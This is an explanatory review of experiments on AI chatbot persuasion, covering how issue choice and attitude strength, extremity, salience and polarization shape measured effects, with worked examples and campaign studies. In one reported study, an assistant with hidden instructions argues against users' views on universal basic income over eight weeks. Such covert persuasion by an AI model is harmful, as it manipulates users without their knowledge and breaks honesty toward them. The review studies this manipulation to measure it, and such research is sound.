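# How the choice of issue and the strength of prior attitudes affect measured AI persuasion

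## What the experiments measure and what makes an attitude strong

AI persuasion is the use of AI-generated text or speech to change what people believe or support. Current research is mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and mostly uses survey experiments. In these experiments, people state an opinion on a political question, talk with a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and state their opinion again. Anyone who runs a chatbot could hold such conversations with millions of people at once. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

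Conversations with a chatbot usually do better than that in experiments, but how much better varies widely. Some researchers find shifts of two or three points on a scale from 0 to 100, and others find shifts of more than ten. It is hard to say why an effect was small or large, because the experiments differ in their chatbots, participants and issues, and people hold firm views on some issues and hardly any on others.

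### A typical experiment

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a design typical of the field on an unusually large scale. They collected 76,977 sets of responses from 42,357 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 language models and 707 political issues.

Each participant passed a short writing test, gave some personal details and received one political issue at random. Participants then rated a policy on three scales from 0 to 100, which asked whether they supported it, thought it was a bad idea, and expected it to have good consequences. The climate policy, for example, was to reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing became more expensive. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" answers so that a higher number always meant more agreement. Participants also typed out their reasons.

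Chance decided what came next. Most participants talked with a language model under instructions to bring them round to the policy, or to make them agree even more if they agreed already. (A few read a written message instead.) A control group, between 5% and 20% of participants depending on the study, mostly talked with a model about something without politics in it, such as cats, dogs or iPhones. The persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Everyone then answered the same three questions again. The result is a subtraction:

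persuasive effect = mean opinion afterwards in the persuasion group − mean opinion afterwards in the control group

If the persuasion group ends at 59 and the control group at 50, the effect is 9 percentage points (pp). People do not give quite the same answer twice, because they reconsider while typing their reasons or put the slider in a slightly different place. This drift occurs in both groups, so subtracting the control group's result removes it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, but they can become different if people drop out. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and Hackenburg and colleagues checked that their main results held when they replaced the missing answers with those people's earlier ones. Adjusting for each person's first answer also makes the estimate more precise.

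The average persuasive conversation in these studies moved opinion by 9.4 pp overall and by 15.2 pp among participants who initially disagreed with the policy. The overall figure is lower partly because the model pushed everyone in the same direction, including people who already agreed and had little room left to move. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot instead argued against whatever each participant believed about universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to everyone. An average from that design is more comparable to the 15.2 pp figure than to the 9.4 pp figure.

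The reported size of an effect also depends on the units. One openly persuasive conversation in the UBI experiment moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions spread). This was 0.49 points on the five-point answer scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Velez and colleagues also recoded one of their questions as a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, counting neutral answers as votes against. The same conversation shifted this vote by 21 percentage points, presumably because a modest change in opinion was enough to move many people between neutral and support. "Percentage points" can therefore mean points on an opinion scale or a share of respondents, and the two are not interchangeable.

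All of these figures measure the effect of a conversation that took place. The UBI experiment mainly tested what happens when nobody arranges one. For eight weeks, some of its 3,160 participants used a general-purpose assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view of UBI whenever the subject came up naturally. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation, and 40% of them never had a conversation in which UBI came up. The standard design also measures opinion within minutes of the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. A change of opinion also doesn't guarantee a change in behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the amount by which a version of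 the chatbot raised support for a petition did not predict how much it raised the rate of signing.

### Extremity, strength, salience and polarization

A moderator is a feature of a person or an issue with which the size of an effect varies. Initial disagreement is a common one. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, two of the three versions of the conversation had a larger effect on people who initially disagreed with the model, and the third showed no clear difference. Because people are randomly assigned to the persuasive conversation but not to their initial views, a larger effect among those who disagreed does not show that disagreement made the effect larger.

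Most arguments about which people are hard to persuade, and on which issues, depend on four possible moderators that researchers often confuse with one another.

Attitude extremity is how far a person's opinion is from the middle of the scale. Someone at 80 and someone at 20 hold opposite but equally extreme opinions, since both are 30 points from the midpoint of 50.

A strong attitude is usually defined as one that is durable, meaning it persists and resists change, and that has impact, meaning it influences a person's other judgments, how they handle information and how they behave. *Attitude Strength* (Petty, Siev and Briñol, 2023) traces this definition to 1995. If a strong attitude is by definition one that resists change, then "strong attitudes resist persuasion" is true whatever an experiment finds. To make the claim testable, researchers have to measure something else beforehand.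 Usually they ask how important the issue is to the person and how certain the person is of their view, then check whether the answers predict how far that view moves.

Besides importance and certainty, Petty and colleagues discuss other attributes that may make an attitude strong: how much a person knows, how quickly the attitude comes to mind and whether it rests on moral conviction. They advise treating these attributes separately because researchers have not generally agreed on how to group them. Importance may therefore still matter even if certainty makes no difference in an experiment.

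Petty and colleagues also list extremity among these attributes, as do Miller and Peterson in their list for political scientists, which helps explain why people confuse it with strength. Extreme opinions may well be stronger on average, but DeMarree, Petty and colleagues, in *Documenting Individual Differences in the Propensity to Hold Attitudes With Certainty*, treat the two as conceptually independent. A nearly neutral opinion can be more stable than a very positive one if its holder is more certain of it. The confusion persists in current work. Velez and colleagues report whether their effects varied with the "strength" of people's earlier attitudes, but they measured distance from the midpoint, which is extremity. This measure is convenient because every before-and-after experiment already contains it, whereas importance and certainty need separate questions. Hackenburg and colleagues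 did ask such questions.

Issue salience is how much attention the public and the media give an issue. Partisan polarization is how far supporters of rival parties differ on an issue. For example, if Labour supporters average 75 on a proposal and Conservative supporters average 30, they are 45 points apart.

The changing of the clocks in spring and autumn shows how extremity, strength, salience and polarization can vary separately. A man who has just lost an hour's sleep puts his support for keeping summer time all year at 95 out of 100. His attitude is extreme but weak, because he has never thought about the question before and would drop to 60 if a colleague mentioned how dark January mornings would be. His neighbour, a nurse who works nights, has a moderate but strong attitude. She has weighed the question for years, cares about the answer and puts herself at 55, quite sure that the arguments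 nearly balance. The issue is salient for only two weekends a year, and it is hardly polarized if supporters of the rival parties hold much the same mix of views.

### Moderators that belong to people and moderators that belong to issues

The man and the nurse differ in extremity and strength, which are person-level moderators because they vary among people who discuss the same issue. Salience and polarization are the same for both of them. These are issue-level moderators, which describe the issue and vary from one issue to the next. But issues also differ in how many participants hold strong attitudes about them. Most participants may hold strong attitudes on a question that has divided a country for decades, while very few will on an obscure point of planning law.

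Suppose that a persuasive conversation moves weakly held attitudes by 12 points and strongly held ones by 4, whatever the issue. Suppose also that 80% of participants hold weak attitudes on issue A, compared with 20% on issue B.

| | Effect on weakly held attitudes | Effect on strongly held attitudes | Share holding weak attitudes | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue A | 12 | 4 | 80% | 10.4 |
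| Issue B | 12 | 4 | 20% | 5.6 |

The average shift is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.4 points for issue A and 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6 points for issue B. On either issue, a person with a weak attitude moves 12 points and a person with a strong attitude moves 4, so the 4.8-point gap comes entirely from the different shares of weak and strong attitudes, not from the issue itself. A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that people are nearly twice as easy to persuade on issue A.

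The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose that strength makes no difference, and that everyone moves 10.4 points on issue A and 5.6 on issue B because of something about the issues themselves. The last column of the table would be the same. If a researcher then pooled equal numbers of participants from both issues and compared them by strength, those with weak attitudes would move 9.4 points on average, because four fifths of them come from issue A. Those with strong attitudes come mostly from issue B and would move 6.6. Strength would appear to protect people from persuasion even though it has no effect.

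Researchers can tell these two possibilities apart by measuring each person's attitude strength and comparing people within the same issue. If weak and strong attitudes on the same issue move by different amounts, strength moderates persuasion among people. If a gap between issues remains among people whose attitudes are equally strong, it comes from something about the issues or from some other difference between the people who discussed them. These comparisons require many participants per issue, because small groups produce gaps by chance. Real cases will often mix the two possibilities. Years of public attention may harden people's opinions, in which case salience affects persuasion through attitude strength.

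A campaign that only wants to know its likely average effect on issue B may not care which account is right, but the accounts imply different results elsewhere. If attitude strength determines how far people move, a chatbot should still be able to move the minority who have no firm view on a famous issue a long way. If the issue itself determines it, those people should be about as hard to move as everyone else who discusses it.

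### Familiar contests and unfamiliar issues

Researchers usually choose issues deliberately, and their choice can raise or lower the persuasion they measure. Petty and colleagues note that many persuasion studies avoided topics such as abortion, on which attitudes were likely to be strong, because the researchers assumed that weak attitudes would be easier to change. Velez and colleagues picked UBI partly because they expected its low salience and its appeal across party lines to make persuasion easier. This suited their main purpose because it gave hidden persuasion a favourable test, and hidden persuasion still had little effect. But it also makes the large effect of their single open conversation harder to generalize to an issue that people have argued about for years. The choice also assumes that people's views on UBI are probably not settled because the issue gets little attention.

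The contrast that has drawn the most attention comes from experiments by Lin and colleagues, which Vargiu and Nai summarize. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate it argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In a similar experiment in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits.

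Fame and party loyalty may explain the gap, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. One concerned a national choice between candidates, and the other a policy in a single state. Voters in the presidential race had probably also heard far more of the arguments already, so the small effect may reflect how few new arguments the chatbot could offer them more than any general limit on its ability to persuade. Researchers disagree about whether experiments on unfamiliar issues overstate what AI can do and whether experiments on famous partisan contests understate it. Much of what they conclude about the power of AI persuasion depends on the answer.

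## The view that firmly held attitudes resist persuasion

A long-standing explanation for these differences is that people defend some opinions much more than others. When a question matters to them and they know where their party stands, they notice what a persuader wants, argue back and change their views little. Most people have no counterarguments on an obscure point of planning law. If this explanation is right, a researcher who picks obscure issues will measure a large effect that is a poor guide to persuasion on elections, abortion or immigration.

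### Why a strong attitude might hold

The usual definition of a strong attitude comes from a 1995 book edited by the psychologists Richard Petty and Jon Krosnick. That definition includes resistance to change, so it is more useful to ask what makes strong attitudes resistant than whether they are.

Counterarguing could explain why firmly held attitudes would resist persuasion. In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), people examined arguments against their prior beliefs for longer, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker than arguments that supported those beliefs. Someone who has cared about an issue for years presumably has more material for a refutation.

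An attitude may also be harder to change when it is tied to other beliefs. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) cites Kristin Luker's research on abortion activists, who could not separate their views on abortion from their beliefs about sexuality, gender, religion and family. To change those views, a persuader would have had to unsettle many of the activists' other beliefs too. An opinion about daylight saving time has few such ties.

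The remaining mechanism is identity. Taber and Lodge compare attitudes to possessions that people have put time and thought into and don't like to give up. They think this is especially true of attitudes that are part of who a person is. A loyal partisan, for example, may feel that conceding a point on immigration means conceding it to the other party.

A chatbot can answer every counterargument immediately and patiently, so it might reduce resistance that comes from counterarguing. Good answers seem less likely to reduce resistance that comes from loyalty to a party.

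Some evidence suggests that public attention hardens opinions. Kiousis and McCombs (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Effects and Attitude Strength*, compared 11 political figures during the 1996 US presidential election and found that those who received more media attention were more salient to the public and attracted stronger attitudes. This is a correlation, and journalists may write more about people who already provoke strong feelings.

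The link between attitude strength and resistance can also vary with the persuasion technique. Petty and colleagues point to recent research suggesting that some techniques work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones. How a chatbot argues could therefore matter as much as how strongly people hold their attitudes.

### Zaller's model: receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller built resistance into a wider theory of public opinion in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In his Receive-Accept-Sample model, a message changes someone's opinion only if it reaches them and they then accept it:

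chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it

Political awareness, meaning how closely a person follows politics and how much they know about it, makes people more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept one that conflicts with their values or party loyalties, which Zaller calls predispositions. Aware people are better at spotting the conflict. According to a course handout, *Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist such a message only if they have the "contextual information" to see that it conflicts with their predispositions.

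Some invented numbers show the consequence for a message that conflicts with everyone's predispositions:

| Political awareness | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

People with moderate political awareness change their attitudes most. They follow politics enough to hear the message but not enough to reliably notice that it conflicts with their own side's position. People with low awareness would usually accept the message, but most of them never hear it.

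In the chapter *Tests of the one-message model*, Zaller (1992) distinguishes intense messages from faint ones and familiar issues from unfamiliar ones. When a message is intense and the issue is familiar, even people who pay little attention to politics will hear the message and be able to connect it with their values, so political awareness makes less difference to whether people resist it. Nearly everyone should therefore be able to resist persuasion on a well-known partisan issue.

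A chatbot experiment changes the chances of reception in the first column of the table, because participants in a nine-minute conversation receive the message whether or not they follow politics. If the chance of reception rises to 1 for everyone, the chances of attitude change become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the least aware become the easiest to persuade. With three groups of equal size, the average chance of change rises from 0.18 to 0.47, although nobody's attitude has become weaker. Reception still matters outside the standard design. In the UBI experiment, for example, many participants never discussed the subject with the hidden persuader.

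Acceptance also depends on the issue. A chatbot can argue for a policy without mentioning which parties support it. On a well-known issue, participants already know where the parties stand and can resist arguments from the other side. On an obscure issue, they may be unable to tell that an argument comes from the other side, so even a well-informed person might accept it. An effect on an obscure issue could therefore shrink once the parties took public positions and opponents started to reply. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to citizens who hear two opposing streams of messages, which is closer to an election campaign than a conversation with one persuader is.

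The "sample" in the model's name refers to how people answer surveys. In *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, another chapter of the 1992 book, Zaller argues that people answer from the considerations that happen to be on their mind rather than from a single settled attitude, so their opinion changes when the balance of those considerations changes. Suppose that a person's support for a policy is the share of their considerations that favour it. If someone with one consideration on each side accepts four new arguments for the policy, their support rises from 50% to 83%. The same four arguments, also accepted, would move someone with ten considerations on each side only from 50% to 58%. A small effect on a familiar issue is therefore not proof that people were defending their views. In the model, recent considerations also come to mind most easily, so a survey taken minutes after a conversation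 will measure the new arguments' influence when it is strongest.

*The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) tested Zaller's model on Canada's 1988 election, in which the main issue was a proposed free trade agreement with the United States. The data came from a survey that interviewed 3,609 voters, about 80 a day for 47 days. Reception worked as Zaller described, with 65% of the most aware third knowing where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third. The results did not support his account of acceptance, because among voters who had received the messages, the more aware were no better at forming an opinion in line with their values and party.

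Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that when parties debate an issue fiercely during a campaign, everyone who hears them can connect the parties' messages with their own values. That weakens Zaller's claim about awareness, but it fits the broader view that people are hard to persuade on well-known issues. Their more serious criticism is that the predictions of Zaller's model depend on how intense and familiar a message is, and both are defined so loosely that a researcher can explain almost any result afterwards.

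Two decades after the book, Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, still defended the core model but thought he had given too much attention to opinions that political leaders create and too little to those they cannot easily shape. He was particularly troubled by Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give them little weight when they vote. A chatbot that changes someone's answer about an obscure policy may likewise have little effect on what that person does.

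### Taber and Lodge's experiments on motivated reasoning

Politically motivated reasoning is thinking that protects a political conclusion a person already holds. Taber and Lodge argue that people automatically like or dislike a politician or policy before they think about it deliberately, and that this feeling steers their reasoning. People may therefore fail to be fair even when they sincerely try.

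Two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University in New York tested this view on the issues of affirmative action and gun control. Six questions measured each student's position, and four measured how strongly the student felt about it. The extremity of students' positions and the strength of their feelings correlated at no more than 0.20, so researchers should treat the two separately.

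In one task, the students could open eight of the 16 hidden arguments on a board, each labeled with the organization it came from, such as the National Rifle Association (NRA), which opposes gun control. In the other, they rated four arguments for a policy and four against it on a scale from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge took the arguments from interest groups and party platforms and edited them to be similar in length and complexity. They told the students to be even-handed because the students would have to explain the controversy to others. In the second experiment, the students also wrote down their thoughts about some of the arguments.

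The students generally rated arguments for their own side as stronger, though those with weak views or little political knowledge often showed little or no such bias. Students with strong views or a lot of knowledge spent four to seven seconds (25 to 50%) longer on opposing arguments. They seem to have used the extra time to look for faults, since opposing arguments drew more written comments, almost all of them critical. When students could choose which arguments to read, the knowledgeable ones took 70 to 75% of theirs from like-minded groups. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for example, opened about six arguments from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

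Reading both sides also moved the students' views further apart. Among the most knowledgeable third of those who rated arguments about affirmative action, differences in attitude grew by about 27%, so a supporter and an opponent who started 40 points apart would have finished about 51 apart. Students with weak views did not polarize this way, and neither did those who had rated the arguments evenly.

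These experiments support the idea that people with strong views judge arguments less fairly, but the evidence on attitude strength is mixed. The difference between how students with strong and weak views rated the arguments was statistically significant for affirmative action but not for gun control. Knowledge had a clear effect on which sources students chose, while the effect of attitude strength was inconsistent. Many of the comparisons used groups of only about 20 students. No group answered the questions twice without seeing any arguments, so some of the change may be ordinary drift in students' answers.

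The students also read arguments from both sides, whereas a persuasive chatbot presents one side and adapts to the replies. Taber and Lodge accept that strong, credible evidence can persuade even committed people. They expect resistance to hold only up to some tipping point, which they did not try to locate.

### What real campaigns achieve

Evidence from elections is harder to dismiss because it comes from real campaigns and mostly from ordinary voters. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments on American campaigns with nine new studies. The campaigns used mail, phone calls, home visits and advertising. The averages below come from the earlier experiments and are in percentage points of the vote or the nearest available measure.

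| Type of contest and timing | Average effect (pp) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |

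An effect of 0.13 points means that a campaign persuades about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman argue that the effect is this small mostly because of the party label. In a general election, a voter who knows nothing else about a candidate still knows the party, and few voters now hold views that conflict with their party's. Campaigns seem able to persuade voters in primaries and on ballot measures, where the ballot has no such label. The evidence is firmer for ballot measures, because the confidence interval for the primary effect includes zero, although Kalla and Broockman describe that effect as significant too.

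Their own studies help rule out the possibility that the campaigns were just bad at persuading. One canvassing organization they worked with raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. In experiments during the last two months of the 2016 general election, the same organization had an average effect of almost exactly zero.

One of these studies is hard to explain by attitude strength alone. In late August 2016, the canvassers raised support for the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio by about six points. The effect had disappeared when the researchers surveyed the same voters again closer to the election, and canvassing in the final weeks had no detectable effect even immediately afterwards. Ohio's voters already had party loyalties in August, so those loyalties alone don't explain the change. Either their views of the candidates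 hardened during the autumn, or the campaign had by then told them what the canvassers could tell them.

Kalla and Broockman also did not find a consistent effect among independents, who should have been easier to persuade if party loyalty were the main obstacle. Their results show that voters are hard to persuade in general elections. However, they did not measure how strongly each voter held a view, so they could not show that strong attitudes are the reason.

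They also describe three exceptions close to election day, with the warning that all three could be flukes:

- Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view, many of whom did not know that the Republican senator was not consistently pro-choice. Its letters moved the vote by about 4 points.
- In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor's support for an unpopular law on which toilets transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to move towards the governor's opponent and white voters away, so the organization took many white voters off its list.
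- In Ohio's presidential race that year, the organization used its earlier experiments to choose whom to visit and gained nearly 3 points.

In each case the candidate was unusual and the campaign had spent heavily on finding persuadable people. A chatbot can ask people in the first minute of a conversation what they care about, which would make the search much cheaper, but it would not make the people it found easier to persuade.

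### What this implies for AI experiments

If this view is right, tests on obscure or low-stakes issues should make AI seem more persuasive than it would be in the contests people worry about. An obscure issue is still the right test for a company that wants to sway a little-known planning decision. But readers could infer little about a presidential election from an average over many policies, such as the one Hackenburg and colleagues reported, unless the researchers also showed how the effect varied with the importance of the issue.

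The view also implies that, within a single issue, people who are certain of their opinion and find it important should move less than others. It further implies that a more skilled chatbot should have a smaller advantage over a less skilled one in a general election than on a ballot measure. The difference in results between the Harris–Trump experiment and the one on psychedelic drugs is consistent with this view, but also with other explanations.

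### Backlash and the failure to replicate

The main objection to this view is that its most striking evidence has often failed to replicate. If people defend strong attitudes by arguing back, a challenge should sometimes leave them more convinced. Taber and Lodge themselves describe the earlier evidence for this as weak. The most cited study, a 1979 experiment on the death penalty by Lord, Ross and Lepper, asked participants whether their views had become more extreme instead of comparing their answers before and after. Many researchers who made that comparison found no polarization. Later work has often failed to find this backlash, and Velez and Liu have looked for it on the issues that matter most to each participant.

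Taber and Lodge blamed the early failures on bland arguments and poor measurement. People have no reason to defend themselves against an argument that stirs no feeling, and a single question leaves someone who starts near the end of the scale little room to register a more extreme view. This is a reasonable defence of the older theory, but if resistance needs provocation, a courteous chatbot may meet less of it than an attack advertisement.

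Firmly held attitudes can resist persuasion without producing backlash. Suppose a conversation moves people with weak attitudes 12 points towards the chatbot's position. People with strong attitudes would show backlash if they moved 4 points away from it, but they would also have resisted if they moved 4 points towards it, since that is only a third as far. Experiments that find no backlash rule out movement away from the chatbot's position, but people with strong attitudes may still have moved less than others. Biased judgement of arguments doesn't settle whether strong attitudes resist persuasion either, since a person can call an argument weak and still give it some weight.

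If people rarely argue back against opposing messages, or if doing so has little effect, then identity and an attitude's ties to other beliefs must account for most of the resistance to persuasion. Neither Taber and Lodge's experiments nor the campaign studies tested those mechanisms directly, so the resistance would be harder to explain.

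## The view that persuasion moves most people by similar amounts

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that supporters and opponents of a policy usually move towards an argument by similar amounts. If firmly held attitudes resisted persuasion, the two groups should respond very differently. If Coppock's claim also holds for arguments from a chatbot, experiments on obscure issues may be a better guide to famous ones than the previous view allows.

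### Why the gap between groups stays

Suppose that 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and that an argument for it raises support by 5 points in each group. Support is now 75% and 35%, so the groups are still 40 points apart. Someone who polled them only afterwards might conclude that the argument had failed, because the change is visible only in comparison with people who never heard it. On a graph, the two groups' opinions with and without the argument form parallel lines, which explains the book's title.

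Coppock limits the claim to persuasive information, meaning facts and arguments meant to move an attitude in a particular direction. The claim does not cover group cues, which tell people who supports what and can move their attitudes in opposite directions. For example, when voters learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republican voters usually become more favourable to it and Democratic voters less so.

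The strong form of the hypothesis is that an argument has exactly the same effect on everyone. Coppock accepts that this is easy to refute, since a large enough experiment could detect the difference between a 3-point effect and a 5-point one. The weak form is only that no group moves in the opposite direction to the argument. The claim that matters most for AI experiments lies between the two. It holds that groups differ, but by too little to matter politically, and that threshold is a matter of judgement.

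Why would people who disagree so much respond alike? In a 2019 draft of the book, Coppock considers Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a person should assign to a claim A after seeing evidence B:

P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) ÷ [P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not A) × P(not A)]

A sceptic who sees a 1% chance that climate change is real reads a report that the earth is warming. If the sceptic thinks scientists would publish such a report with a probability of 99% if climate change is real and 98% if it isn't, the report raises the 1% to only 1.01%. Another sceptic who also started at 1%, but thought the report had only a 10% chance of being published if climate change isn't real, would rise to about 9%. How far people move therefore depends heavily on what they think the evidence shows. Coppock infers that if people reason this way at all, they must interpret evidence in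 broadly similar ways. But he says his experiments show whether an argument changes minds, not how.

### Supporters and opponents in the same experiment

In one of the book's experiments, some participants read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, in favour of a flat income tax, and others read nothing. The participants were 860 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and 518 policy professionals, such as political staffers and journalists. The effects below are in points on a seven-point scale.

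| Participants | Effect at once | Effect after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, Republicans | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Mechanical Turk, Democrats | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Professionals, Republicans | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Professionals, Democrats | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Democrats who read the article moved towards a Republican senator's proposal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans simply reject the other side's arguments. Coppock calls this clear evidence of persuasion in parallel. However, the changes were not really parallel, because Republicans on Mechanical Turk moved about twice as far as Democrats, the equivalent of 19 points compared with 9 on a scale from 0 to 100. On the original scale, the parties were just over one point apart without the article, and reading it widened the gap by more than half a point.

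People also moved by unequal amounts in two experiments by Guess and Coppock, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Arguments for a higher minimum wage moved opponents by 0.77 scale points, moderates by 0.55 and supporters by 0.35. The other experiment redesigned the 1979 death penalty study that had seemed to show backlash. Replacing two pieces of evidence against the death penalty with two in favour raised support by 0.68 points among its supporters and by 0.23 among its opponents.

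People who disagreed with the argument moved most in the minimum wage experiment and least in the flat tax experiment. These results support the weak form of the hypothesis well and count against any simple rule that opponents are harder to move. However, a twofold or threefold difference is large enough to matter to a campaign.

### Twenty-seven experiments, each run twice

A few experiments could show similar effects by chance. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) examined 27 survey experiments from several social sciences, each run first on a nationally representative American sample and then on Mechanical Turk.

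Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix divided participants into 16 overlapping groups by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race. They estimated each treatment's effect within each group, then compared each group's effects in the original experiments with those in the repeats, using a method that allows for random error in both. A slope of 1 would mean a perfect match, and the slopes ranged from 0.71 for liberals to 1.01 for moderates. The original and repeat experiments gave significantly different effects for the same group in 59 of 393 comparisons. They never gave significant effects in opposite directions.

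Similar results in the two samples could mean that all groups respond alike or that groups differ in the same ways in both samples. To find out which, the researchers compared groups within each experiment. If older people responded more to a particular message, for example, they should have done so both times. Mostly, the groups that moved furthest in the original experiment did not move furthest in the repeat, and nearly all the groups' effects were close to the experiment's average. The researchers concluded that people differed little in how they responded.

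The evidence is a little thinner than the published total of 101,745 responses suggests. *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* explains that this total counts some surveys several times and includes people who took the surveys but not the experiments in question. The analyses used 69,599 observations, and their estimates do not change. Many of the groups were small, though, and random error in small groups can hide real differences. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix expect that larger samples would reveal some, but they argue that differences that need such large samples to detect can't be very big.

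Their results also hint that effects differ much more between experiments than between people. The original and repeated versions could match so well only because some experiments had larger effects than others both times. If all 27 had produced the same effect, there would have been no pattern of larger and smaller effects to match. The experiments differed in their messages and questions as well as their issues, so the issue may not be the reason. But people can clearly respond similarly even when effects differ greatly between experiments.

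### Forty-nine campaign advertisements

In most research, the message, audience and timing all change from one study to the next. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, used the same design throughout. In 29 separate weeks between March and November 2016, they showed American participants either one or two current presidential campaign advertisements or, as a control, a car insurance advertisement. They tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

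The average advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The next table shows how the effect on opinion of the candidate varied, and includes one figure corrected in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. A difference smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

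| Comparison | Difference in effect (five-point scale) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats rather than Republicans | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Independents rather than Republicans | 0.023 | 0.051 |
| Battleground states rather than others | −0.008 | 0.033 |
| General election rather than primaries | 0.123 | 0.067 |
| Outside group rather than campaign as sponsor | −0.012 | 0.043 |
| Attack rather than promotion | −0.017 | 0.046 |

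The advertisements in this study worked, if anything, better in the general election than in the primaries, and independents were no easier to move than partisans. Both results fit poorly with the view that attitudes harden when voters can rely on party labels. Kalla and Broockman, by contrast, found that campaigns persuaded voters in primaries but hardly ever in general elections.

One result favours the older view. Democrats moved by 0.106 points in response to pro-Democratic advertisements, while pro-Republican ones had no detectable effect on them. Republicans showed no such pattern. A formal test also rejected the hypothesis that every group responded equally to every advertisement when the outcome was opinion of the candidate. The test for voting intention did not reject it, but came closer to doing so than the article indicated, because the article misprinted the P value of 0.0961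 as 0.96.

### How much small effects can vary

A small average effect leaves little room for groups to differ. If nobody moves backwards and the average effect is 0.7 points, half of the voters can move by at most 1.4 points on average, and only if the other half don't move at all. With an average of 9.4 points, as in the chatbot conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, half could move by nearly 19 points and the rest not at all. So if a study with a small average effect finds that groups differ by only a point or so, that finding is much less informative about chatbots than it sounds.

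The effects of advertisements do vary relative to their average size. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck estimated the standard deviation of the true effects at 0.07 points for opinion of the candidate and 2 percentage points for voting intention, both larger than the average effect. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) used a larger archive of 617 advertisements that 51 campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives standard deviations for vote choice of 1.4 points in 2018 and of 0.5 and 0.3 points in two sets of races in 2020, roughly half the average effect. If a chatbot's effects varied across issues in the same proportion, an average of 9.4 points would come with a standard deviation of nearly 5, so effects of 5 points on one issue and 14 on another would be unremarkable.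 There is no strong reason to expect the same proportion, because these studies compared advertisements rather than issues, but small absolute differences between advertisements don't guarantee small differences in a chatbot's effects.

Coppock responds that absolute differences are what matter in politics. That is reasonable for a campaign choosing between advertisements, but less useful for a persuader whose average effect is several times larger.

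A more basic problem is that none of the main studies behind this view was designed to compare issues. The 49 advertisements from 2016 all concerned one presidential race. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix say they asked what happens when the same experiment is run on different people, with the message, outcome and setting held constant. Coppock does report the same pattern on dozens of policy issues, but only in the sense that groups respond similarly within each issue. That would still be true if everyone moved 2 points on abortion and 12 on daylight saving time.

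### When people choose what they hear

In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), five political scientists discussed Coppock's book while he listened without replying. John Sides objected that survey experiments force people to take in information, whereas public opinion outside them often doesn't move in parallel. He also asked whether it still counts as persuasion in parallel if one party moves two or three times as much as the other, or whether motivated reasoning is holding one side back. Eunji Kim added that most persuasive messages now come with group cues, which the book's argument leaves out.

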